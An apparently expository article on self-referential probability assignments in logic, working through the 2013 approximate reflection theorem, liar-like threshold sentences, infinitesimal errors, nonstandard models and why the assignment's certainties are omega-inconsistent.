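# Omega-inconsistency and nonstandard models in self-referential probability assignments

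## What is a self-referential probability assignment, and what does approximate reflection promise?

In logic, a probability assignment is a function that gives every sentence of a formal language a number from 0 to 1. Sentences that the axioms prove get 1, sentences that they refute get 0, and the rest can fall anywhere in between. The assignment is self-referential if the language contains a symbol intended to represent the assignment itself. Some sentences are then about the probabilities of other sentences, and some are about their own.

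Those few bring back the liar paradox, "This sentence is not true". In the 1930s Alfred Tarski used the paradox to prove that a language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. But in 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, that a language can contain a symbol for its own probability assignment, and that the assignment can be right about its own values to within any nonzero margin of error, however small. Some of the errors are infinitely small without being zero, and the statements about itself to which the assignment gives probability 1 cannot all be true of the ordinary natural numbers.

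Christiano had the idea and brought it to a week-long workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the result that March, the four of them spent the week proving that one version after another could not work, and a day after the workshop was due to end they found one that did. They wanted a reasoner that can trust its own conclusions. Tarski's theorem is an obstacle to this, and so is Löb's theorem, which says that a theory that proves "if this theory proves φ, then φ" already proves φ. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove that statement for every φ. Yudkowsky was thinking of AI systems that build successors and would have to use weaker mathematics at each step, though he added that the new result did not yet remove that obstacle.

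Logicians already had two standard responses to Tarski. One defines truth for each language in a richer language above it. The other lets some sentences, including the liar, be neither true nor false. According to the 2013 paper's introduction, which MIRI excerpted when it released the *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, the second response leaves too much undefined. No predicate in such a language tests whether a sentence is undefined, and many sensible properties that matter to anyone interested in self-reference are also undefined. Assigning a sentence a probability between 0 and 1 gives more information than calling it undefined, and people already treat most meaningful claims as more or less probable.

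### Sentences about their own probability

Arithmetic is about numbers, so a sentence of arithmetic can refer to another sentence only through a number that stands for it. Gödel coding assigns each sentence φ such a number, called its code, much as a computer stores text as binary digits. The language has a name for every natural number, and ⌜φ⌝ is the name of φ's code. If we add a function symbol P to the language, P(⌜φ⌝) < 1/2 is an ordinary formula about a number, with the intended reading "the probability of φ is below one half". We write P(φ) as shorthand for P(⌜φ⌝).

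Self-reference comes from the diagonal lemma. For any property F that the language can express, there is a sentence δ such that arithmetic proves δ ↔ F(⌜δ⌝), so δ is equivalent to the claim that δ itself has F. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, gives the short proof. Arithmetic can define a substitution function, sub, which takes the code of a formula φ(v) with one free variable v, and a number n, and returns the code of φ(n). Let ψ(v) be the formula F(sub(v, v)), and let δ be ψ(⌜ψ⌝), which is F(sub(⌜ψ⌝, ⌜ψ⌝)). By the definition of sub, sub(⌜ψ⌝, ⌜ψ⌝) is the code of ψ(⌜ψ⌝), which is δ. So δ is equivalent to F(⌜δ⌝). Gödel's incompleteness paper contained the lemma implicitly, and Rudolf Carnap seems to have been the first to state it, according to *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics and the Surprise Test Paradox* (2014).

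If F is "has probability below 0.3", the lemma yields a formal version of Yudkowsky's example, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The statement is true if you assign it 29% and false if you assign it 30%. A threshold sentence is any sentence that, like this one, is equivalent to a claim that its own probability is below, above or equal to a stated number.

Sentences about their own probability are less artificial than they look. Campbell-Moore adapts a story in which Alice is up for promotion and her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. Alice cannot act, so she seems to lack confidence exactly when she does lack it. She will therefore get the promotion if and only if her degree of belief that she will get it is below one half. Egan and Elga argued in 2005 that a rational person in a case like this should not believe this equivalence. That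 may work for Alice, but it doesn't help with the formal counterpart, a sentence π equivalent to P(π) < 1/2, because there the equivalence is a theorem of arithmetic, and anyone certain of arithmetic must accept it.

One could also design the language so that no such sentence exists. Campbell-Moore considers two ways to do this. One is a hierarchy of languages, each with a probability symbol only for the languages below it. The other is a logic in which "it is probable that" attaches to sentences the way "not" does. Neither can easily express a generalisation over all sentences, such as "all tautologies have probability 1", which is an axiom of probability theory. The diagonal lemma holds for any language that can express this axiom by ordinary quantification and contains enough arithmetic.

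A reasoner whose probabilities obey the usual axioms cannot have perfect knowledge of them. Suppose it always knew with certainty whether a sentence's probability was at least 1/2. Let π be a sentence equivalent to the claim that π has probability below 1/2. Both cases lead to a contradiction. If π has probability at least 1/2, the reasoner is certain of that and therefore certain that π is false, so π has probability 0. If π has probability below 1/2, the reasoner is certain of that and therefore certain that π is true, so π has probability 1.

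Inconsistency can arise even without knowledge of every value. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) starts from a minimal theory that includes necessitation, the rule that if the theory proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence has probability 1. The theory becomes inconsistent when we add the axiom that if a sentence has probability 1, then the claim that it has probability 1 also has probability 1.

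### Two probabilities, and what coherence asks of one of them

The word "probability" now refers to two things that are easy to confuse. The outer probability ℙ is a function, defined outside the language, that assigns each sentence a real number from 0 to 1. The inner probability P is a symbol in the language, and it could stand for anything until something ties it to ℙ.

Coherence is a condition on ℙ alone. It has three parts:

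- ℙ(φ) = 1 whenever φ is a logical truth;
- ℙ(φ) = ℙ(ψ) whenever φ and ψ are logically equivalent;
- ℙ(φ) = ℙ(φ ∧ ψ) + ℙ(φ ∧ ¬ψ) for all φ and ψ.

The draft of the 2013 paper listed "contradictions get 0" in place of the second condition. Readers of Nate Soares's *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* tried to derive the second condition from the draft's list and could not. When the second condition is included, the clause about contradictions follows from the other conditions.

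It is more useful to think of a coherent ℙ as a lottery over models, where a model is a structure in which every sentence of the language is either true or false, and ℙ(φ) is the chance of drawing a model in which φ is true. Every such lottery clearly satisfies the three conditions. Soares describes a construction that shows the converse, that every coherent ℙ can be represented by such a lottery. The construction goes through the sentences of the language in a fixed order, skipping any that earlier choices already settle. It adds each remaining sentence φ with probability ℙ(φ) conditional on the choices so far, and otherwise adds ¬φ. The result is a complete consistent theory, one that settles every sentence without contradiction, and the chance that it contains φ is exactly ℙ(φ). Every consistent theory has a model, so a lottery over complete theories gives a lottery over models. A commenter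 on Yudkowsky's announcement checked that this gives a probability measure in the textbook sense, including countable additivity, which means that the chance that one of a sequence of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their chances, even when the sequence is infinite.

The lottery also shows how ℙ differs from P. Each model has its own interpretation of P, so P(φ) varies with the model drawn, while ℙ(φ) is one fixed number. Coherence doesn't require them to agree. For example, a coherent assignment can have ℙ(φ) = 0.6 while P(φ) is 0.2 in a quarter of the models (by weight) and 0.9 in the others. Soares gives a starker example in which ℙ(φ) is 1 but ℙ assigns probability 0 to the sentence "P(φ) = 1".

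### Approximate reflection

What ties the two together is a reflection principle. Say that ℙ is certain of a sentence when it gives the sentence probability 1. Approximate reflection is then the following condition, for every sentence φ, including those that contain P, and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

If ℙ(φ) is 0.6, then ℙ is certain that P(φ) lies between 0.59 and 0.61, and between 0.5999 and 0.6001, and so on for every open interval around 0.6 with rational endpoints. It need not be certain that P(φ) is 0.6. (The endpoints may lie outside the range from 0 to 1, which is how the principle covers sentences whose probability is exactly 0 or exactly 1.)

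This small allowance blocks the argument about π, since an assignment that gives π exactly 1/2 does not have to be certain on which side of 1/2 P(π) falls. The allowance is also hard to shrink. Soares shows that replacing "if" with "if and only if" leads to a contradiction, using a sentence G equivalent to P(G) < 1. Under the stronger principle, ℙ(G) < 1 would hold exactly when ℙ is certain that P(G) < 1, and therefore exactly when ℙ(G) = 1.

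Coherence prevents the one-way version from being trivial. A commenter on the announcement worried that ℙ could satisfy the principle by assigning probability 1 to every sentence of the form a < P(φ) < b. But "P(φ) < 0.4" and "P(φ) > 0.5" exclude each other, so a coherent ℙ cannot assign probability 1 to both.

The same observation gives a converse of sorts, the contrapositive of approximate reflection:

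if ℙ(a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b.

To see why, suppose ℙ(φ) were below a. For any rational c below ℙ(φ), approximate reflection makes ℙ assign probability 1 to P(φ) lying strictly between c and a, and so probability 0 to its lying between a and b inclusive. The argument for a value above b is the same. The condition "> 0" is met by any positive probability, however small. If ℙ assigns even a one-in-a-million probability to P(φ) lying between 0.2 and 0.3 inclusive, then ℙ(φ) does lie there. An assignment with approximate reflection therefore gives probability 0 to its own values being off by any given positive rational amount or more.

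The open intervals have become closed ones, so ℙ may be certain that P(φ) < 0.3 even when ℙ(φ) is exactly 0.3. A strict inequality about P therefore supports only a weak one about ℙ. Replying to commenters, one of the paper's authors called this a minor loss and compared it to programming, where programmers don't rely on exact comparisons between floating-point numbers.

### The existence theorem

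A theorem from 2013 shows that an assignment meeting both conditions always exists. Let T be any consistent theory that can code its own sentences and handle the rational numbers, such as Peano arithmetic (PA, the usual axioms for the natural numbers) or the standard axioms of set theory. If we add the symbol P to the language of T, there is a coherent ℙ, defined on all sentences of the extended language, that assigns probability 1 to every axiom of T and satisfies approximate reflection.

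The first public draft stated the reflection clause only for sentences without P. A commenter pointed out that this made the theorem trivial, since an assignment using only the values 0 and 1 would satisfy it. The proof already covered the extended language, so the error was only in the statement.

That proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which concerns functions whose values are sets. The function maps each coherent assignment A to the set of all coherent assignments that are certain of the open intervals in which A's probabilities lie. A fixed point is an assignment that belongs to its own set, so it is certain of the open intervals in which its own probabilities lie. The proof shows that such an assignment exists but does not give a way to compute one. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* later sought an example that can be defined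 explicitly.

Approximate reflection is a fact about ℙ, stated from outside. The natural way to express it inside the language, as a single quantified sentence about P, is inner reflection. However, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that ℙ cannot assign positive probability to inner reflection together with ℙ's own coherence.

The other limit is that the base theory's own axioms do not contain P. With PA as the base, this affects induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has one induction axiom for each property expressible in the language of arithmetic, and adding P to the language does not add axioms for the new properties. For instance, if some sentence in a list φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, … has P(φₙ) < 1/2, there should be a first such sentence. This is an instance of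 induction for a property that mentions P, and the theorem as stated does not make ℙ certain of it. The commenter who raised the point suggested letting T contain P, provided T is consistent with the interval statements for every coherent assignment. One of the authors agreed that this looked as if it would work.

### Nonstandard numbers and omega-inconsistency

In the intended model of PA, the natural numbers are exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on. Any model with exactly these natural numbers is called standard, whatever else it contains. PA also has nonstandard models, which contain infinitely large numbers as well. To show this, we can add to PA a new name c and the axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2 and so on. Any finite number of these axioms hold in the standard model if c names a large enough number. By the compactness theorem, a set of sentences has a model if every finite subset has one, so PA and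 all the new axioms hold together in some model. In that model, c names a number larger than every standard one.

If a model has an infinitely large number c, it also has the fraction 1/c, which is greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every standard n. Such a positive quantity is called an infinitesimal, and only nonstandard models have them. Infinitesimals obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so half of 1/c is a smaller infinitesimal, and c times 1/c is 1. Approximate reflection allows P(φ) to differ from ℙ(φ) by an infinitesimal. When ℙ(φ) = 0.6, ℙ assigns probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) differs from 0.6 by less than 1/n" for each standard n. A model in which the difference is 1/c satisfies all of these sentences.

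For a model to be standard in the language with P, its interpretation of P should also behave like an ordinary function. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* makes this precise by replacing the function symbol with a relation between three numbers, read as "the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b". In a standard model, this relation must give the correct intervals for some actual function from sentences to real numbers between 0 and 1, though that function need not be ℙ.

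A theory is omega-inconsistent if it proves "some number has property F" but also proves, for each standard number 0, 1, 2 and so on, that this number does not have F. (Omega is the logicians' name for the sequence of standard natural numbers.) Such a theory can still be consistent, because a proof has finitely many steps and can use only finitely many of these refutations, which leaves open that some larger number has F.

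The textbook example is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove its own consistency, so adding this axiom does not produce a contradiction. In arithmetical form the axiom is "some number is the code of a proof in PA that 0 = 1". Yet for each standard number, PA proves that the number does not code such a proof. The theory is therefore consistent but omega-inconsistent, and all its models are nonstandard. In each model, the number that supposedly codes a proof of 0 = 1 is larger than every standard number and does not correspond to any actual finite proof.

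## What probability do liar-like sentences receive?

Approximate reflection determines the probability of a liar-like sentence, though by itself it does not determine the probability of an undecided sentence of arithmetic. The truth of a liar-like sentence depends on its own probability, and every value but one leads to a contradiction. With the remaining value, P has infinitesimal errors. How much of the probability these errors affect depends on the sentence.

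### A threshold of 0.3

Yudkowsky's Whitely sentence is a sentence W equivalent to "P(W) < 0.3". Coherence gives W and "P(W) < 0.3" the same outer probability.

Suppose ℙ(W) were 0.29. Since 0.29 is between 0.28 and 0.3, approximate reflection implies that ℙ assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(W) is also between 0.28 and 0.3. Then ℙ also assigns probability 1 to P(W) < 0.3, which is equivalent to W, so ℙ(W) is 1, not 0.29. The same argument rules out every value below 0.3, since 0.3 can always be the upper end of the interval.

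Now suppose ℙ(W) were 0.31. This lies between 0.3 and 0.32, so ℙ assigns probability 1 to P(W) > 0.3. It then assigns probability 1 to W being false, so ℙ(W) is 0, which contradicts the assumption. Any other value above 0.3 leads to a contradiction in the same way.

The only remaining value is 0.3, where neither argument applies because ℙ need not be certain which side of 0.3 P(W) falls on. Ruling out the other values doesn't show that 0.3 is possible, but the existence theorem does, because it guarantees that some coherent ℙ satisfies approximate reflection, and every such ℙ must give W exactly 0.3. The same argument works for any rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1, so π, whose threshold is 1/2, gets exactly 1/2. Quinn Maurmann's blog post *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) describes the threshold as the only stable value.

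For each standard n, ℙ assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(W) is within 1/n of 0.3. In the lottery over models, the models that violate this condition for any given standard n therefore have total weight zero. By countable additivity, the models that violate at least one of these conditions also have total weight zero. So with probability 1, the model drawn satisfies all of them, and in that model P(W) either equals 0.3 or differs from it by an infinitesimal.

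W is equivalent to P(W) < 0.3, and ℙ(W) is 0.3, so P(W) is strictly below 0.3 in exactly 30% of the models by weight. In those models, P(W) is less than 0.3 by an infinitesimal amount.

In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky illustrates this with a reasoner who thinks there is about a 30% chance that its probability for W is a tiny bit under 0.3, and a 70% chance that it is a tiny bit over. The first half follows from the derivation, but the second half does not. We have shown only that P(W) is at least 0.3 in the other 70% of the models, where it may be exactly 0.3. W on its own therefore guarantees infinitesimal gaps in only 30% of the models, weighted by probability.

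### Sentences that approximate reflection does not settle

The direction of the inequality matters. Let H be a sentence equivalent to P(H) > 0.3. Maurmann calls sentences like this truth-tellers. If ℙ(H) is above 0.3, then ℙ is certain that P(H) > 0.3, and so ℙ(H) = 1. If ℙ(H) is below 0.3, then ℙ is certain that H is false, and so ℙ(H) = 0. Both values are consistent with the assumptions that led to them, since 1 is above 0.3 and 0 is below it. The argument doesn't rule out exactly 0.3 either, so the candidates are 0, 0.3 and 1.

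Maurmann found this unsatisfying because Löb's theorem settles the analogous case in ordinary logic, where a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. He tried to prove a probabilistic version of the theorem that would narrow down the three values, but failed. The probabilistic version of Löb's argument uses a sentence about its own probability, and the inequality in that sentence would have to be strict at one step, so that ℙ can be certain of it, and weak at another. The classical proof has no such distinction. Maurmann left open whether some other argument could narrow the values down.

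Sentences about exact values behave similarly. Suppose E is equivalent to P(E) = 0.3. If ℙ(E) is not 0.3, then ℙ assigns probability 1 to P(E) ≠ 0.3, so ℙ(E) = 0. The only possible values of ℙ(E) are therefore 0 and 0.3. If E is instead equivalent to P(E) = 0, these two values coincide, and ℙ(E) is again fixed, this time at 0.

### A threshold of 1

Let G be a sentence equivalent to P(G) < 1. It refutes the "if and only if" version of approximate reflection but causes no contradiction under the one-way version.

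If ℙ(G) were below 1, ℙ would assign probability 1 to P(G) < 1, and hence to G, which is a contradiction. Here the threshold is 1 and no probability can exceed it, so ℙ(G) = 1.

ℙ therefore assigns probability 1 to P(G) < 1. Since ℙ(G) is 1, approximate reflection means that ℙ also assigns probability 1 to P(G) > 1 − 1/n, for each standard n. Countable additivity combines these conditions as it did for W, so with probability 1 the model drawn has P(G) below 1 by an infinitesimal. The conditions have to be separate sentences, one for each standard n, because a single sentence with "for every n" inside the language would also cover the nonstandard n and rule out the infinitesimal gap. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, points out the same pattern in the 2013 construction, where ℙ assigns probability 1 to the claim that some number has a property, but, for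 each standard n, probability 0 to the claim that a number up to n has it.

ℙ gives G probability 1 even though G is false on its intended reading, where P stands for ℙ and G means that ℙ(G) is below 1. Stuart Armstrong pointed this out in the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, using a version of G with −1 < P(G) < 1, and he worried that the problem might get worse. We have just proved that G has probability 1. If that proof also worked inside the formal theory, the theory would seem to prove P(G) = 1 and therefore the negation of G. ℙ would then give probability 0 to a theorem.

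Christiano replied that we can prove ℙ(G) = 1 but the system cannot. The proof depends on the statement "if ℙ(G) < 1, then ℙ(G) = 1", which is true because of approximate reflection. The corresponding statement about P, "if P(G) < 1, then P(G) = 1", has outer probability 0 because ℙ assigns probability 1 to P(G) < 1. Another commenter, Benya, drew the general lesson that a true statement about ℙ can have a counterpart about P to which ℙ assigns probability 0. Armstrong's derivation shows that adding the missing step to the statements to which ℙ assigns probability 1 would make them inconsistent. Since those statements are consistent, the step cannot follow from them.

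### A sentence equivalent to "my probability is 0"

In the same comment thread, tickli asked whether the existence theorem produces only nonstandard models and argued that it does, using a sentence Z equivalent to P(Z) = 0.

If ℙ(Z) were positive, it would be greater than 1/n for some standard n. ℙ would then assign probability 1 to P(Z) > 1/n, and therefore to Z being false, so ℙ(Z) would be 0. This is a contradiction, so ℙ(Z) must be 0. On the intended reading this makes Z true, so ℙ assigns probability 0 to a true sentence about itself.

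ℙ assigns probability 1 to Z being false, and therefore to P(Z) not being 0. By approximate reflection, it also assigns probability 1 to P(Z) being within 1/n of 0, for each standard n. So with probability 1, P(Z) is a nonzero infinitesimal, which tickli concludes is positive.

The last step relies on P never being negative. Approximate reflection doesn't guarantee this, since an open interval around 0 also contains negative numbers, and P(Z) could be a negative infinitesimal. We can either add an axiom that P takes no negative values, or replace "P(Z) = 0" with "P(Z) ≤ 0" and leave the rest of the argument unchanged. With the second option, certainty that Z is false is certainty that P(Z) > 0, so no extra axiom is needed.

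Z is nearly the negation of G. The negation of G is equivalent to P(G) ≥ 1, which is the same as P(¬G) ≤ 0 if the probabilities of a sentence and its negation always add up to 1.

Maurmann's post contains a more general relative of Z, which came out of his attempt on Löb's theorem. Take any sentence θ (informally, "Santa Claus exists"), and let L be equivalent to "if P(L) > 0, then P(θ) = 1". When ℙ(θ) is below 1, ℙ is certain that P(θ) is not 1, so L becomes equivalent, with probability 1, to P(L) ≤ 0. The argument about Z then gives ℙ(L) = 0. Yet the conditional is true if we read P as ℙ, because its "if" part is false. Maurmann calls this "a bullet that the reflection principle has to bite". He compares it to the liar, where ℙ would also need infinite precision to recognise the truth.

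### Why G and Z affect all of the probability

For W, the infinitesimal gap is required only in models where P(W) is strictly below the threshold. The total probability of those models is the probability of W, which equals the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 therefore raises the minimum total probability of models with a gap from 30% to 90%. At a threshold of 1, W becomes G, and the models with a gap have total probability 1.

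Now let W′ be equivalent to the weak inequality P(W′) ≤ 0.3. The same elimination gives ℙ(W′) = 0.3, but now the false case requires a strict inequality. W′ is false in 70% of the models, where P(W′) is infinitesimally above 0.3. In the others, P(W′) may be exactly 0.3. Lowering the threshold to 0 raises the share of models where the sentence is false to 100% and gives the version of Z with "≤".

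W differs from the other two because of where its threshold lies. When the threshold is intermediate, ℙ divides its probability between the two sides, one of which includes the threshold. When the threshold is at the end of the scale, ℙ assigns all of its probability to the side that excludes the threshold.

We could even do without G and Z by using only the sentences like W with thresholds 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. The first sentence limits the total weight of models without infinitesimal errors to at most 0.1, the second to at most 0.01, the third to at most 0.001, and so on. Their total weight must therefore be 0.

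### Splitting a sentence in two

One of the paper's authors agreed with tickli that the models must contain infinitesimals, then asked whether ℙ can give positive probability to any single model, and guessed that it cannot. tickli replied with a proof sketch based on a sentence that splits the probability of another sentence into two parts.

Let φ be any sentence with positive probability, and choose a rational number p strictly between 0 and ℙ(φ). The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S equivalent to

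φ ∧ P(φ ∧ S) < p.

S is true when φ is true and the conjunction of φ and S has inner probability below p. There are again three cases.

- If ℙ(φ ∧ S) is below p, then ℙ is certain that P(φ ∧ S) < p. The second half of S is then certain, so S has the same truth value as φ with probability 1, and ℙ(φ ∧ S) equals ℙ(φ). But ℙ(φ) is greater than p.
- If ℙ(φ ∧ S) is above p, then ℙ is certain that P(φ ∧ S) > p, so it is certain that S is false, and ℙ(φ ∧ S) is 0.
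- Only ℙ(φ ∧ S) = p is left.

By coherence, the other part, φ ∧ ¬S, has the remaining probability, ℙ(φ) − p. For example, if φ is W, which has probability 0.3, and p = 0.1, then S splits W into parts with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. S implies φ, so φ ∧ S is equivalent to S, and ℙ(S) is also p.

The table lists the four sentences, with n standing for any standard positive whole number.

| Sentence | Equivalent to | Value of ℙ | What ℙ is certain of about P |
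|---|---|---|---|
| W | P(W) < 0.3 | 0.3 | P(W) is within 1/n of 0.3 |
| G | P(G) < 1 | 1 | P(G) is below 1 and above 1 − 1/n |
| Z | P(Z) = 0 | 0 | P(Z) is above 0 and below 1/n, if P is never negative |
| S | φ ∧ P(φ ∧ S) < p, with 0 < p < ℙ(φ) | p | P(φ ∧ S) is within 1/n of p |

### No complete theory has positive probability

Suppose some complete theory C had positive probability c. Then every sentence in C would have probability at least c, because it is true whenever the lottery draws C.

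Start with a logical truth, which has probability 1 and belongs to C. Split it into two parts of probability 1/2 each. C is complete and consistent, so it contains exactly one of the two. Split that part into two sentences of probability 1/4, and again C must contain exactly one of them. After k steps we have a sentence in C with probability 1/2ᵏ. If c were one in a million, twenty steps would be enough for a contradiction, since 1/2²⁰ is slightly less than one in a million. Any other positive c fails after some finite number of steps. (In tickli's version, p lies between a third and two thirds of ℙ(φ), so each part has less than two thirds of the probability of the whole. This shrinks to zero too, only more slowly.)

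The sentences true in a model form a complete theory, so no single model can have positive probability either. By countable additivity, any countable collection of complete theories also has probability zero, so ℙ must spread its probability over uncountably many of them.

This uncertainty would remain even if the base theory were the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, which the existence theorem allows. ℙ would then assign probability 1 to every true sentence without P and 0 to every false one. But the splitting sentences contain P, and they would still divide the probability into halves, quarters and eighths.

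Every theory can have probability zero individually while a set of them together has positive probability. Similarly, a point chosen at random from a line segment has probability zero of being any particular point, but probability 1/2 of landing in the left half. So the splitting argument alone does not exclude standard models as a group, which requires the infinitesimal gap in a sentence such as G.

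## In what sense is the assignment omega-inconsistent about itself?

Omega-inconsistency is a property of theories, and ℙ is a function, so we apply the term to the theory consisting of all sentences to which ℙ gives probability 1. We call these sentences the certainties of ℙ. The sentence G, which is equivalent to P(G) < 1, is enough to make this theory omega-inconsistent. Campbell-Moore noted this pattern in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, and we can fill in the steps that lead to it.

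### The certainties as a theory

If φ and ψ each have probability 1, so does their conjunction, because it fails only if φ or ψ fails, and each of those has probability 0. The same holds for any finite number of sentences with probability 1. A proof uses finitely many premises, so anything provable from these sentences also has probability 1. A contradiction has probability 0, so no contradiction is provable from them. The sentences with probability 1 therefore form a consistent theory that contains all its consequences, and this theory proves φ exactly when φ has probability 1.

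The theory contains the base theory T and the reflection axioms for ℙ, which are the statements a < P(φ) < b for every sentence φ and all rational a and b with a < ℙ(φ) < b. It leaves many sentences open, such as W, which has probability 0.3.

Unlike PA, this theory has no list of axioms that a program could generate. If a program could list the certainties, we could compute ℙ to any precision. To find ℙ(φ) to within some margin, we would run the program until it listed a statement placing P(φ) in an interval narrower than the margin. Approximate reflection guarantees that such a statement turns up, and its contrapositive guarantees that ℙ(φ) lies in the interval or at one of its ends. But *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* explains why computing ℙ this way is impossible for a coherent assignment over a theory like PA. We could compute ℙ(φ) more and more precisely until we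 had ruled out either 0 or 1, and this would separate the sentences that PA proves from those it refutes, which no program can do.

### From G to omega-inconsistency

We already know that the certainties include P(G) < 1 and, for each standard positive n, P(G) > 1 − 1/n. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* derives these two facts, for a version of G with an extra lower bound, and uses them to draw a conclusion about standard models. To get omega-inconsistency we need one more fact, which has to come from the base theory:

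every number below 1 is at most 1 − 1/n, for some positive whole number n.

This is a form of the Archimedean property. If T proves it, the certainties include "there is a positive n with P(G) ≤ 1 − 1/n".

Let F(n) be "n is positive and P(G) ≤ 1 − 1/n". The certainties prove that some number satisfies F. But they also refute F(0), because 0 is not positive, and F(n) for every other standard n, because P(G) > 1 − 1/n is a certainty. The certainties are therefore omega-inconsistent.

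ℙ assigns probability 1 to P(G) being above 0.9, above 0.99 and above 0.999999. It also assigns probability 1 to the statement that some member of the sequence 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … is at least P(G). If a search tries n = 1, 2, 3, … and stops on finding that P(G) ≤ 1 − 1/n, ℙ assigns probability 1 to the search stopping, but also to it not stopping within the first million steps, or the first billion. The derivation doesn't need countable additivity.

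### What the base theory has to supply

T has to prove the Archimedean property. If the values of P are fractions, PA is strong enough to prove it. P(G) is then p/q for some positive whole numbers p and q. Since P(G) is below 1, p is at most q − 1, so P(G) is at most 1 − 1/q, and we can take n = q. In a nonstandard model, q can be infinitely large, as it is for G. In set theory, the values can be real numbers, and the property is a textbook theorem.

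A different base theory might combine PA for the whole numbers with the usual algebraic axioms for the probabilities, and have no axiom linking the two. Some models of this theory contain only the ordinary whole numbers but have infinitesimals among the probabilities. In such a model, P(G) could be below 1 and above every 1 − 1/n. So the rule that only nonstandard models contain infinitesimals also depends on the Archimedean property.

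The step can fail more badly when P is a three-place relation, read as "the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b". Suppose T has no axioms about this relation. Then we can take the ordinary natural numbers, declare every statement of this form true, and let ℙ give 1 to every sentence that is true in the resulting model and 0 to every other sentence. This ℙ is coherent and satisfies approximate reflection. The sentences it gives probability 1 are omega-consistent, since they are all true of the ordinary numbers. But they give no information about ℙ, because they place every probability in every interval.

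*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* avoids this by taking as its base theory everything that holds in all standard models. In each standard model the relation gives the correct intervals for some function, so the base theory includes two further sentences. One is that a probability never lies in two intervals that don't overlap. The other is that a probability strictly below b is also strictly below b − 1/n for some n. With these two sentences, the argument from G works as before.

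### The failure of numeral additivity

We can restate the result in terms of probabilities. Campbell-Moore's thesis defines a condition that we can call numeral additivity (her name is N-additivity):

ℙ(some n has F) = the limit, as n grows, of ℙ(at least one of 0, 1, …, n has F).

Anyone who meets this condition and is 90% confident that some number has F must be almost 90% confident that some number below a large enough bound has F. Coherence alone allows the left side to be larger than the right but not smaller, because if one of the numbers from 0 to n has F, then some number has F.

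For the property F that we built from G, the left side is 1. On the right side, each of the statements F(0), F(1), F(2), … has probability 0, so any finite number of them joined by "or" also has probability 0. The limit is therefore 0, and the two sides differ by 1, the largest difference possible.

A gap of this size amounts to omega-inconsistency. Campbell-Moore also defines a weak version of the condition, which rules out only the case where a generalisation has probability 0 and all its instances have probability 1. She notes that an assignment meets the weak version if and only if its certainties are omega-consistent.

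Smaller gaps violate the full condition without making the certainties omega-inconsistent. For example, the claim "there is a positive n with P(W) ≤ 0.3 − 1/n" is equivalent to P(W) < 0.3, and so to W, which has probability 0.3. Each instance of the claim has probability 0, so the gap is 0.3.

Gaps can also arise without self-reference. PA doesn't refute "some number codes a proof in PA that 0 = 1", so a coherent assignment over PA may give this sentence probability 0.1, while every instance gets 0. We can avoid that gap by choosing another assignment, but every coherent ℙ that satisfies approximate reflection has the gap for G, provided its base theory proves the Archimedean property.

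### A standard model in which G is false

The reflection axioms alone do not cause the omega-inconsistency. They allow P to be off by an infinitesimal, but they are omega-consistent. If we take a standard model of the base theory and interpret P as ℙ itself, every reflection axiom is true, because it places a value of ℙ in an interval that contains it. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* mentions this model in passing, and a commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* used a standard model of set theory in the same way, with any function in place of ℙ.

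The model must be able to represent the values of ℙ, some of which are irrational. For example, let D be equivalent to "P(D) squared is less than 1/2". ℙ(D) must then be 1/√2, or about 0.707, by the elimination argument we used for W. If T required the values of P to be rational, no standard model could satisfy the reflection axioms for D, and those axioms would be omega-inconsistent for a reason unrelated to G. Real-valued probabilities and the three-place relation both avoid this problem.

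In the standard model where P is ℙ, P(G) is exactly 1. G is equivalent to P(G) < 1, so G is false there. Everything that the base theory and the reflection axioms together prove is true in this model, so they do not prove G, and they are omega-consistent. This improves on an answer Benya gave in the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. Stuart Armstrong had asked whether the reflection axioms might break the system, and Benya replied that they must be consistent because ℙ assigns them all probability 1. That argument can't show omega-consistency, because ℙ also assigns probability 1 to G.

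ℙ assigns G probability 1 even though the axioms don't prove G. This happens because the axioms depend on ℙ. If ℙ(G) were below 1, one of the axioms would put P(G) below 1 and so prove G, which would force ℙ(G) to be 1, a contradiction. When ℙ(G) is 1, no axiom puts P(G) below 1.

Another assignment, A, gives 1 to every sentence that is true in our standard model and 0 to every sentence that is false. A is coherent, it is certain of the base theory and of every reflection axiom for ℙ, and its certainties are omega-consistent. It is also certain that P(G) is exactly 1, which is true of ℙ but false of A, because A(G) is 0. In the fixed-point proof, A and ℙ both belong to the set of assignments that are certain of ℙ's intervals, but only ℙ is a fixed point. So A gives a complete and omega-consistent description of ℙ, which ℙ itself cannot give.

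### Certainty about a falsehood

When Armstrong objected that G is false, Christiano replied that ℙ knows its own values only to within an infinitesimal, which is too coarse to separate a value of 1 from one just below it. He also thought it was not much of a problem that ℙ gives probability 0 to each exact value of P(G), since P(G) is a real number between 0 and 1.

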